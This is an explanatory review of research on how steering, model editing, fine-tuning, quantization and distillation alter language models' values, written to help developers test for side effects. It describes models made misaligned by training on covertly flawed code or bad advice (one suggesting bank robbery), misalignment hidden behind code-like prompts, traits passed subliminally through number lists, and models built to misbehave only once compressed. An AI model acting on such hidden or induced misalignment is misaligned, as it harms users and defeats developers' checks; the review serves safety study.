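In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering directions for traits such as flattery or malice. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it further. To find the direction for flattery, researchers write five pairs of standing instructions, with one in each pair encouraging flattery and the other discouraging it. They ask the model 20 questions under each instruction, which gives 200 answers. They then average the activations for each kind of instruction and subtract one average from the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, adds that a program can do all of this from a written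 description of the trait.

Izawa and colleagues steered two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards and away from six traits: malice, flattery, fabrication, humour, passion and helplessness. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Steering strengthened the traits but reduced coherence, which fell sooner and more steeply when the researchers steered towards a trait than away from it.

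For five of the six traits, steering lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the model's prose had already broken down. A developer who checked only MMLU scores would have missed this damage.

*PERSONA* (2026) reports that its steering method preserved or slightly improved scores on MMLU and on a test of truthfulness. However, the method sets a new dose for each prompt, and on MMLU the doses were close to zero. The result shows that a program can learn when not to steer a model, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a full dose.

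Izawa and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of the model that would produce the effect. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. Steering just three of them, all in the same layer, strengthened the traits with much less loss of coherence. So steering a few heads can change the character of a model's answers on almost any subject.

It is less clear whether this amounts to a change of values. Izawa and colleagues call the three units "Style Modulation Heads" because they mostly affect style, and a rater may give a high score for malice to text that merely sounds like a film villain. *Persona Vectors in Games* is better designed to test for a change of values because it also records the moves the model chooses in strategic games.

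### How an edit changes one answer

ROME and MEMIT, which followed it the same year, set the pattern for much of the later work on model editing. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an editor first finds a layer that matters for recalling the tower's location. The editor does this by disturbing the model's activity and seeing where restoring it brings back the answer "Paris".

The next step is to calculate a small change to that layer's weights, *W*. Let *k* be the layer's input when the model reads "Eiffel Tower", and let *r* be the output that would lead to "Rome". The simplest change that works is

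*W*′ = *W* + (*r* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

With these weights, the input *k* produces exactly *r*. The output for any other input *q* changes by the same correction, *r* − *Wk*, multiplied by (*k*ᵀ*q*) / (*k*ᵀ*k*), which measures how much *q* overlaps with *k*. An overlap of 0.2 adds a fifth of the correction, and the output doesn't change if there is no overlap. ROME uses a version that reduces the effect on common inputs, and MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers.

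Finally, the editor tests the model on rewordings and on unrelated questions. An edit can fail both tests because, under the formula, a rewording that overlaps little with *k* may receive little of the correction, and an unrelated question that overlaps a lot may receive much of it.

### Editing moral answers

For *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) wrote more than 1,200 edits that replace an ordinary moral judgement with an odd one. One edit changes a model's judgement of cheating in an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They tested most of their methods on GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, and counted how often the new judgement became the model's top answer.

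| Method | Edited sentence | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 79% | 27% |
| LoRA (training small add-on weights) | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 18% | 16% |

A person who came to see cheating as creative would presumably also see "bending the rules during an exam" as creative. After a ROME edit made the model call cheating creative, it usually didn't use that word for the reworded action. ROME had mostly changed which word followed a particular phrase, which a developer could easily mistake for a change in the model's moral outlook. LoRA's edits carried over much better to reworded actions, which is closer to what a changed judgement would look like.

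None of the methods changed judgements about other actions much, though Ripa and Davies warn that their test of this was limited. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. They edited newer chat models, including Llama-3-8B, to give a harmful or a benevolent answer about one scenario. A single edit broadly shifted the models' accuracy on other moral scenarios. Judgements about justice and virtue shifted the most, and those about duties shifted the least.

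A fall in moral accuracy could mean that an edit reversed a model's standards, or that the model now gives every scenario the same verdict or answers at random. The researchers used a balanced set of acceptable and unacceptable actions, so a model doing either of the last two would score about 50%. The score would have to fall well below that to show that the edit had reversed the model's standards. The two studies also used different models and counted different things as side effects, so they don't establish how far a typical moral edit spreads.

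### Side effects of factual edits

Edits unrelated to morality can also affect moral answers. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten factual edits to Llama-3-8B with ROME. They gave the original and the edited model the same prompts and let both write freely. One language model then proposed a description of how the answers differed. Another had to use that description to judge whether the original or the edited model had written answers it had not seen before.

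On 135 sets of prompts about personality and values, an average of 41 descriptions passed this test. The edited model often went off topic and mentioned Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. It also justified harm or deception more readily and endorsed dominance over others more often. When the researchers reduced the same prompts to a choice between "yes" and "no", the two models looked almost identical.

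These differences were real but modest. The descriptions that passed scored an average of 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The moral drift is less certain than the drift in topic, because it comes from a language model's summary of many descriptions, and Pope and colleagues did not test that summary. The procedure does not always find differences, since a different model, altered to forget Harry Potter, produced no valid descriptions on the personality prompts.

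Damage can build up unnoticed when developers make many edits in a row. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), a model's general language ability held steady at first, deteriorated quickly after the tenth round of edits and then collapsed almost entirely. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) found that successive edits with ROME or MEMIT usually reduced success on updated programming tasks to zero.

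Newer methods can make many more edits before the model degrades, mainly by keeping its weights from growing with each edit. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), four earlier methods reduced language scores almost to zero by about 4,000 edits, while a new one kept most scores stable through 20,877. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that methods that ignore earlier edits substantially damage the model within a few hundred edits, while methods equivalent to making all the edits at once preserve language understanding through 10,000. These tests measure language ability rather than moral answers.

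### Bad code and broader misconduct

The largest side effects come from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Fine-tuning changes a model more broadly than an edit does, because it can adjust weights in every layer. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

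The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the often-quoted 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure code, and the other learned from the same flawed code, but in examples where users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned, which suggests that neither fine-tuning nor flawed code was enough by itself to cause the effect. The misalignment seemed to depend on the assistant in the examples quietly harming its user.

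A later experiment complicates the second comparison. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated it with GPT-4.1. The model trained to write flawed code on request behaved well under ordinary prompts, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the teaching requests in its training data. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either kind of prompt.

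Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect well beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model trained only by rewarding wrong answers, so copying malicious text cannot fully explain it.

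Other models are often less susceptible to this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, and compared how the two versions of each completed 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. In the completion from the secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the insecure version's completion the speaker threatened the person with a gun. But only two of the 12 models, both very large, showed the effect in both of their training runs, although GPT-4o showed it again.

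Misalignment also tended to appear late. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 training steps, before any misalignment was detectable. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could stop training early enough to avoid misalignment and still keep at least 90% of the skill. Early stopping did not work for training on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models worse. The medical results are weaker evidence of a wide effect, though, because many of the test questions were about safety and harm.

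### A persona or a matter of closeness

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that a model learns from its original training text. Quietly harmful advice is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful one, so training on such advice strengthens the malicious character, which then appears in other contexts. To test this, they separated GPT-4o's activations into about two million features and looked for those that became more active after the harmful training. One corresponded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them less misaligned. Because the researchers changed the feature themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

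Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that training on harmful examples changes a model's whole character. They used the model's activations before training to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful examples. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Instructing a model to act evil produced no such pattern. They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and misalignment fell by about half on average.

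The two accounts can be combined, because a malicious character could exist in the model and still respond more strongly to some prompts than to others. Li and colleagues have better evidence against the idea that a single direction controls misalignment after every kind of training. They took the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, and the second model became more misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before the narrow training partly predicted which answers would be misaligned.

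One of the training sets that Li and colleagues used consists of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune. Training on it can also make a model misaligned, so a developer can't assume that changing a model's tastes will affect only its tastes. Mr. B.'s doctors reported no such spread from his new taste in music to his moral judgement.

A model's conduct can also change simply because its answers get shorter. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to give short, plain answers, which cut its typical answer from more than 1,300 characters to 152. The retrained model left out warnings about investment losses about 22 percentage points more often. When Han required the original and retrained models to write answers of the same length, the gap fell to between 3 and 5 points for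 longer answers and disappeared for short ones. The omissions apparently came from brevity rather than recklessness. Han could not confirm from the stored records which model had written each of these same-length answers, so the comparison needs repeating. Even so, it gives reason not to read every lapse in conduct as a change of values.

### Undoing the change

In all these experiments, the size of an intervention does not reliably predict how widely it affects the model's answers. Steering three attention heads changed the tone of answers on any subject, while a ROME edit to a moral judgement often failed to change the same judgement when it was worded differently. Similarity to the inputs used to make the change seems to matter more. The editing formula also applies a correction to inputs that resemble the edited one, and misalignment was worst on prompts that resembled the harmful training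 data. The two mechanisms may differ, but in both cases a developer should check for side effects first on questions closely related to the change, then on less related ones.

A developer can restore the earlier behaviour by stopping the steering or putting back the old weights. But if the steering stops partway through a conversation, the model still reads the answers it gave under steering and may keep answering in a similar way.

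Developers who have not kept a copy of the original model must try to train the change away. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which left only 0.1% of its answers misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, and some kinds of misconduct did not fully return to their original level.

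Dubiński and colleagues looked for problems that remain after such repairs. They asked GPT-4o models ordinary questions, then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as computer code.

| Training | Misaligned, ordinary prompts | Misaligned, code-like prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
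| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Close to zero | 0.41% |

The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the code-like prompts, so the 0.41% that remained after repair shows that repair removed nearly all of the problem. Mixing harmless examples into the training from the start mostly hid the problem instead of removing it. A model trained on the 20% mixture would pass the usual tests but still give a malicious answer more than one time in five when a question looked like code.

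## Experiments that compress a model by quantization

Developers quantize a model to save memory, and unlike most developers who steer or edit one, they want its behaviour to stay the same. But quantization rounds the model's weights, which changes almost all of them slightly, and small changes can add up.

### How rounding changes a weight

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides each weight by a number called the scale and stores the nearest whole number. When the model runs, the program multiplies the stored number by the scale to recover an approximate weight. A common 4-bit version uses whole numbers from −7 to 7, so the scale is the size of the largest weight divided by 7. In this invented group of four weights, the largest is 0.70 and the scale is 0.1.

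| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.04 |

No error can be larger than half the scale, or 0.05 here. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so the scale shrinks to about 0.0055 and the largest possible error to about 0.003.

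One very large weight increases the errors in the rest of its group. If the first weight were 2.80, the scale would be 0.4, and both 0.14 and 0.06 would round to zero. Developers therefore often give each group of 64 or 128 weights its own scale.

The effect of the errors also depends on the inputs. A layer multiplies each weight by an input and sums the results. If all four inputs are 1, the errors partly cancel and the total rises only from 0.58 to 0.60. If the third input is −1 instead, the errors add up and the total rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

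More elaborate methods try to limit this damage. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) describes two common ones. GPTQ chooses the rounded weights that change each layer's output least, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most to the model's activations.

### Why close choices flip

As with two outcomes of nearly equal utility, a small error can reverse a model's choice only if the margin, the gap in probability between the two most likely answers, is narrow. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) proves that the top answer stays the same if every probability moves by less than half the margin. Suppose a model gives a frank answer a probability of 70% and a flattering one 30%. Rounding would have to move one of these probabilities by at least 20 percentage points to reverse the choice.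 If the probabilities start at 51% and 49%, a shift of just over one point is enough.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, treat rounding as random noise added to the margin. If *m* is the original margin and *σ* is the typical size of the noise, the probability that the choice flips is

P(flip) = Φ(−|*m*| / *σ*)

where Φ is the same bell-curve function that converted utilities into choices. A choice whose margin is a tenth of the noise flips 46% of the time. If the margin equals the noise, it flips 16% of the time, and if the margin is three times the noise, about 0.1% of the time.

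Shewale and colleagues tested this on reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models or pick the best of several answers. When they quantized one small reward model to 4 bits, its accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%. But 119 of its 2,985 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Across eight reward models and four 4-bit methods, between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions changed, and larger models generally changed fewer.

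The formula overestimated the number of flips in every test on the main family of reward models, typically by 20% to 45%. It underestimated the number in two of six tests on chat models acting as judges. In one of those two, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

Other researchers also found that most flips occur on close questions. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a model gave its top answer a probability below 70% on 16.3% of questions, but those questions accounted for at least 86% of the flips at 4 bits and at least 98% at 8 bits. One 4-bit version still flipped on 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original had been at least 90% confident.

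Hua and colleagues tested whether uncertainty causes a model's answers to flip when it is quantized. They trained a small model to be more or less certain of its answers before quantizing it, and the less certain versions changed more answers. The training may have altered other things as well, but this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be.

A wide margin protects an answer less well in very small models. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights often became unreliable on questions it had originally answered clearly. This is probably because the rounded model tended to choose an answer by its position in the list, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

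Quantization can leave a model's answer unchanged but reduce its margin. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) reports that only 265 of 9,000 answers about pictures changed when researchers quantized a model to 4 bits. But the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had often moved closer to what it was when the researchers removed the picture's content. A later change to the model might therefore reverse answers that quantization did not.

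### A hidden preference for pandas

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, tested how quantization affects a preference they had put into a model. They told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained fresh copies, the students, on 7,500 of these number lists, which never mentioned pandas but can still pass on the preference. Control models learned from number lists written by a copy without the panda instruction. They trained two models of each kind, with different random seeds, to check that the results did not depend on a single training run.

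Masud and Shefa asked every model for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and recorded the probability that it would answer "panda". At the original 16 bits, this probability averaged 53.1% for one student and 55.8% for the other, compared with 17.3% for the controls. The gap between a student and the controls measures how much of the preference came from the panda-loving teacher. They define net strength as this gap after quantization divided by the gap at 16 bits, so 1 means no change. They quantized the controls in the same way, so the gap excludes most of any general effect of rounding on how often a model says "panda".

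At 4 bits, they compared two methods, HQQ and NF4. Both rounded the same layers in groups of 64 weights, and the overall size of their errors differed by only about 4%. For the first student under NF4, the net strength was

(27.9 − 18.1) / (53.1 − 17.3) = 9.8 / 35.8 = 0.27

The table gives the results for both students. It also includes two models that learned the preference from text about pandas.

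| Version | "Panda" answers, trained on numbers | "Panda" answers, trained on panda text | "Panda" answers, controls | Net strength, trained on numbers | Net strength, trained on panda text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% | 17.3% | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 8 bits, HQQ | 56.5%, 56.9% | 51.6%, 52.1% | 17.1% | 1.10, 1.03 | 1.03, 1.03 |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 60.9%, 66.9% | 50.0%, 51.6% | 16.9% | 1.23, 1.30 | 0.99, 1.02 |
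| 4 bits, NF4 | 27.9%, 29.5% | 53.0%, 51.3% | 18.1% | 0.27, 0.30 | 1.04, 0.98 |

The hidden preference stayed about the same at 8 bits. At 4 bits, HQQ strengthened it and NF4 removed most of it, with nearly the same results in both students. At 3 bits even the untrained model rarely produced "panda", and at 2 bits it no longer produced real words, so those results provide little evidence about the preference.

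### The same errors in different places

To find out why the two methods had opposite effects, Masud and Shefa recorded how much 4-bit HQQ had changed each weight. They shuffled these changes within each group of 64 weights and added them to the original model. Each change kept its size but usually landed on a different weight. Across four random shuffles, net strength ranged from 0.22 to 1.58, a wider range than the difference between the two quantization methods.

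The shuffles show that the size of the errors does not determine what happens to a preference, because the same errors can cancel or add up depending on where they fall, as in the group of four weights. In the two most extreme shuffles, the controls' probability of saying "panda" changed by less than two percentage points, so the errors had mainly affected what the students had learned.

The preference remained inside the model. Training on the number lists had shifted the activations at a middle layer in a particular direction. At 4 bits, both HQQ and random noise of the same size preserved more than 93% of that shift's strength, yet HQQ made "panda" more likely and the noise made it less likely. Masud and Shefa did not measure the shift under NF4, but they found that both quantization methods preserved more than 99% of the change that training had made to the weights.

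An auditor who checked only for the internal signal would therefore have found it but not learned how strongly it influenced the answers. Later layers still have to turn the signal into words. When the researchers rounded the output layer alone to 3 bits, the students' probability of saying "panda" fell to about 42%, although training had never changed that layer. The experiments on patients who played the picture game raised the similar possibility that what someone has learned can persist but guide their choices less.

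The preference was much more stable in the students trained on text about pandas. They learned it so quickly that Masud and Shefa stopped training after nine steps, when its strength roughly matched that of the hidden preference. Neither 4-bit method changed it much when the output layer stayed at 16 bits. The shuffled errors weakened even this openly taught preference in some cases, to a net strength as low as 0.64.

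These results don't establish that a model holds openly taught preferences more firmly, because the students trained on numbers took 342 steps and their weights changed more. Masud and Shefa acknowledge that the larger changes, rather than the hidden way of teaching, may have made the preference fragile. The two groups may also have differed in how many of the 50 prompts were close calls, which an average probability does not show.

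A favourite animal is also a weak stand-in for a value, because nothing else in the model's conduct needs to depend on it, just as little in Mr. B.'s outlook seemed to depend on Johnny Cash. A test of moral choices is a better stand-in. *UniComp* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.6 out of 100 on one such test, and 98.4 after either of two 4-bit methods. If the score is the share of acceptable answers, few can have changed between acceptable and unacceptable, because so few were unacceptable before or after. The near-perfect scores also suggest that most of the choices were easy, so the result is weaker evidence about hard ones.

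### Does compression make models more prejudiced?

Researchers disagree about how quantization affects a model's treatment of social groups. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports that models give new stereotyped answers as they are quantized to fewer bits. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (Kurtskhalia, 2026) found that one compressed model repeated itself more but that none relied more on stereotypes. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found more bias on some measures and less on others.

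Hua and colleagues examined the same question in 50 quantized models. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) compared changes across social groups, and *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) studied how larger models respond to stereotypes in open-ended writing. The six studies differ in nearly every way that could affect the answer.

| Study | Original models | Bits after quantization | Main tests |
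|---|---|---|---|
| Rath and Maliakkal | 3, with 3.8 to 7 billion weights | 3, 4, 6 and 8 | Multiple-choice questions with too little information |
| Kurtskhalia | 3, with 8 to 32 billion | 4 and 8 | Recommending cars and naming countries |
| Marcuzzi and colleagues | 4, with 8 or 14 billion | 3, 4 and 8 | Choices, sentence probabilities and free text |
| Hua and colleagues | 10, with 0.5 to 14 billion | 4 and 8 | Nine sets of fixed choices and four of free text |
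| Wu and colleagues | 3, with 8 or 9 billion | 2 to 4 | Multiple-choice questions and working out whom a pronoun means |
| Ferrara | 2, with 27 and 31 billion | About 2 to 8.5 | Advice, stories and articles |

The number of bits explains part of the disagreement. Rath and Maliakkal took the questions that a model had answered five times at 16 bits without giving a stereotyped answer, and counted how many got at least one stereotyped answer after quantization. At 3 bits, the share was 6.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Phi-3.5-mini. At 4 bits it was between 2.2% and 5.6%, and at 8 bits it was below 1%. Kurtskhalia tested no model below 4 bits, where Rath and Maliakkal found the largest changes.

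Ferrara found a similar threshold. He asked models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and measured the share of responses in which they challenged it, corrected it or declined to continue. The share stayed within five percentage points of its original level down to about 4 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below.

Some of that fall came from a loss of ability rather than a change in attitude. In 26% of its answers, Qwen at 2.8 bits only repeated the opening it was supposed to continue. When it did continue the article, it challenged the stereotype almost as often as before. Gemma at 2.2 bits still continued the articles but endorsed stereotypes more often, by 17 points according to one AI judge and 5 according to another.

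### When a model stops saying "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal used questions that can't be answered from the information given. In an invented example, an old man and a young man stand outside a shop, and the question is which one struggles with his phone. The correct answer is "unknown", while naming the old man fits a stereotype and naming the young man goes against it.

On average, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits, while stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that the models reverted to stereotypes from their original training. But the remaining answers, which went against the stereotype, must have risen almost as much, from about 6.1% to 12.7%. On average, the models became less willing to withhold judgement, but when they did choose a person, they were no more likely to choose the stereotyped one.

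This is still a loss, because a model that guesses about a stranger based on age has dropped a standard its developers wanted it to keep. Some models may also have become more prejudiced. At 3 bits, Mistral-7B chose the stereotyped answer more than a third of the time, which is more often than it would have by picking among the three answers at random.

Bias can even seem to rise or fall depending on how it is measured. Marcuzzi and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Before compression, Llama-3.1-8B assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 73.4% of pairs on one test, and at 3 bits it did so in 66.7%. But on questions that gave too little information to answer, its bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0. They explain that the compressed model assigned lower probabilities to both kinds of sentence. Its preferences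 moved closer to an even split because it had become less certain, and its higher bias score on the questions shows that it had not become fairer.

The same model produced much less toxic language, but its answers to questions became more biased. A single "alignment" score could therefore rise or fall depending on which of these measures it included.

Kurtskhalia measured the range of acceptable answers a model gives by asking for car recommendations 20 times per scenario. In the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, 4-bit quantization made two answers to the same request 5.1 percentage points more likely to name the same brand. In the most extreme case, the original recommended Tesla 13 times out of 20 and the quantized version recommended it every time. Quantization didn't change the model's top choice in this case, only how consistently the model made it.

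The two larger models did not narrow their recommendations in this way. None of the three models became more likely to follow stereotypes, but one of the tests for this had only 23 prompts per model and could have detected only a large effect. These results are compatible with a rise in stereotyped answers to other questions at 3 bits.

### Opposite changes in the same model

Changes can also cancel out in an overall score. Wu and colleagues found that one 3-bit method raised Llama's preference for stereotyped answers about men by about 6 points and lowered its preference for stereotyped answers about women by about 4, while the overall score hardly changed. Overall changes on the type of question that Rath and Maliakkal used were mostly small decreases.

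Hua and colleagues found no general tendency for quantized models to become more or less biased. Yet on one conversation test, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where overall bias had not reliably changed. That figure may be too high, because they used another model to detect bias in free text, and their own checks showed that that model often reported changes where a human saw none. Such switches were also common on multiple-choice tests, which do not have this problem.

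Models of the same size can also react differently, as Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B did at 3 bits. The effect on refusals also varies. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that 4-bit versions of three small models refused harmless requests more often in some cases and less often in others.

The format of a test can matter almost as much as the compression. According to *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), quantizing a small model changed whether its answer was right on 28.7% of maths problems on average. Presenting the worked examples differently to the unquantized model did so on 24.0%. Two research teams using different test formats could therefore get different results from the same compressed model.

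The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title *Quantization Undoes Alignment*. Changes at 8 bits are usually small. At 4 bits, some answers change in both directions, and a few models become more biased on particular tests. Below 4 bits, models are much more likely to lose restraint, along with some of their ability to write and answer questions.

### Testing the compressed model itself

Developers should test the exact weights that people will use, because a quantized model can behave differently from the original and from other models with the same number of bits. HQQ and NF4 both produced 4-bit models from the same students, but the hidden preference was about four times as strong with one method as with the other. The label on a download can also understate the number of bits. Ferrara measured two "3-bit" versions and found that they stored between 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight,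 because their makers had kept some parts at higher precision.

A general measure of quality is not enough to detect changes in stereotyping. Rath and Maliakkal found that perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 2.8% in Mistral at 4 bits. Yet the compressed model gave at least one stereotyped answer to 5.6% of the questions for which the original had given none. Developers need to compare the original and compressed models question by question, including in free text.

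It makes sense for developers to start with questions on which the original model was nearly undecided, since most of the answers that change after quantization are to those questions. But they should also include questions it answered confidently, because some of those answers change too, especially in very small models.

Small changes in a reward model can also affect the systems that use it. Shewale and colleagues had original and quantized reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to maths problems. Depending on the model and the method, the quantized version chose a different solution for 15% to 66% of problems, but the final answer differed for only 3% to 10%. Maths problems usually have one correct answer, which limits the effect of choosing a different solution. A different choice could matter more if the reward model had to choose between a frank reply and a flattering one.

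Masud and Shefa note that researchers have also shown how to build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed. Testing only the original weights would not reveal the bad behaviour.

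## Experiments with distillation and changed architectures

Unlike a quantized model, a distilled student has its own weights, which the teacher can influence only through its outputs. A developer who wants the student to share the teacher's values has to hope that the outputs convey those values.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities for the next word closer to the teacher's. A common measure of the gap between them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

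KL = Σ *p*ₜ(*y*) ln(*p*ₜ(*y*) / *p*ₛ(*y*))

Here *p*ₜ(*y*) and *p*ₛ(*y*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to answer *y*, and the sum is over all answers. The divergence is zero only if the two probabilities are equal for every answer.

Suppose the teacher gives a frank answer a probability of 80% and a flattering one 20%, while the student gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. Training changes the student's score for each answer in proportion to *p*ₜ − *p*ₛ, which is +0.3 for the frank answer and −0.3 for the flattering one. If one update changes the scores by exactly these amounts, the frank answer's score is 0.6 higher than the flattering one's. Softmax converts this difference into a probability of 65% for the frank answer, and the divergence falls to 0.06. But training changes the scores by changing the weights, so the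 same update also affects the student's answers to other questions.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compare three ways of training a student model on a teacher's output. The student can imitate text generated by the teacher, which shows only the words the teacher produced. It can also learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word at each point in that text. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given each word.

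### Equal on the training prompts, different elsewhere

A student can match its teacher exactly on one set of prompts and behave very differently on others. In an invented example, a model's score for a frank answer is *ax* + *by*, where *x* is how useful the truth would be and *y* is how much the user hopes to hear something else. The flattering answer always scores zero. The teacher has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and the student has *a* = 2 and *b* = −3. If no user in the training prompts hopes for a different answer, *y* is always zero, so the two models agree and there is no mismatch for training to correct. When *x* and *y* are both 1, the teacher answers frankly 95% of the time and the student 27%.

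Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that training a student network to match a teacher network's outputs can't reveal a change in the teacher's weights that leaves those outputs the same. They trained small networks to recognize both handwritten digits and clothing, then retrained a copy of each to confuse trousers with sandals. Each copy was the teacher for a student that started as the original network and learned only to match the teacher's outputs for digits.

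In two convolutional networks, a type often used for images, almost none of the teacher's confusion between two items passed to the student. In a narrow network of a simpler kind, the student confused the items about 41% as often as the teacher, and in a simulated quantum network about 95% as often. The teacher's hidden habit was a fault, but a student could miss a good habit in the same way. How much of a new habit passes depends on whether it also changes the outputs the student has to match.

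### Traits passed through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and it is how the students in the quantization experiments came to prefer pandas.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with teachers that loved various animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Each teacher continued lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers, and a filter discarded any answer that had the wrong format or contained anything except numbers and separators. As in the panda experiment, a fresh copy of the model then trained on the remaining answers, which numbered 10,000 in this study.

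Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models. In the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. More worryingly, student models also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

Besides using control students, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's answers, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order and their connection to the prompts. Shuffling sharply reduced transmission of the trait in GPT-4.1 nano, so transmission depended on more than which numbers appeared.

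That result does not hold for every model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher started a list with each number. In small Pythia models, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference they would have learned from the real lists. In four OLMo models, the range was 5% to 36%.

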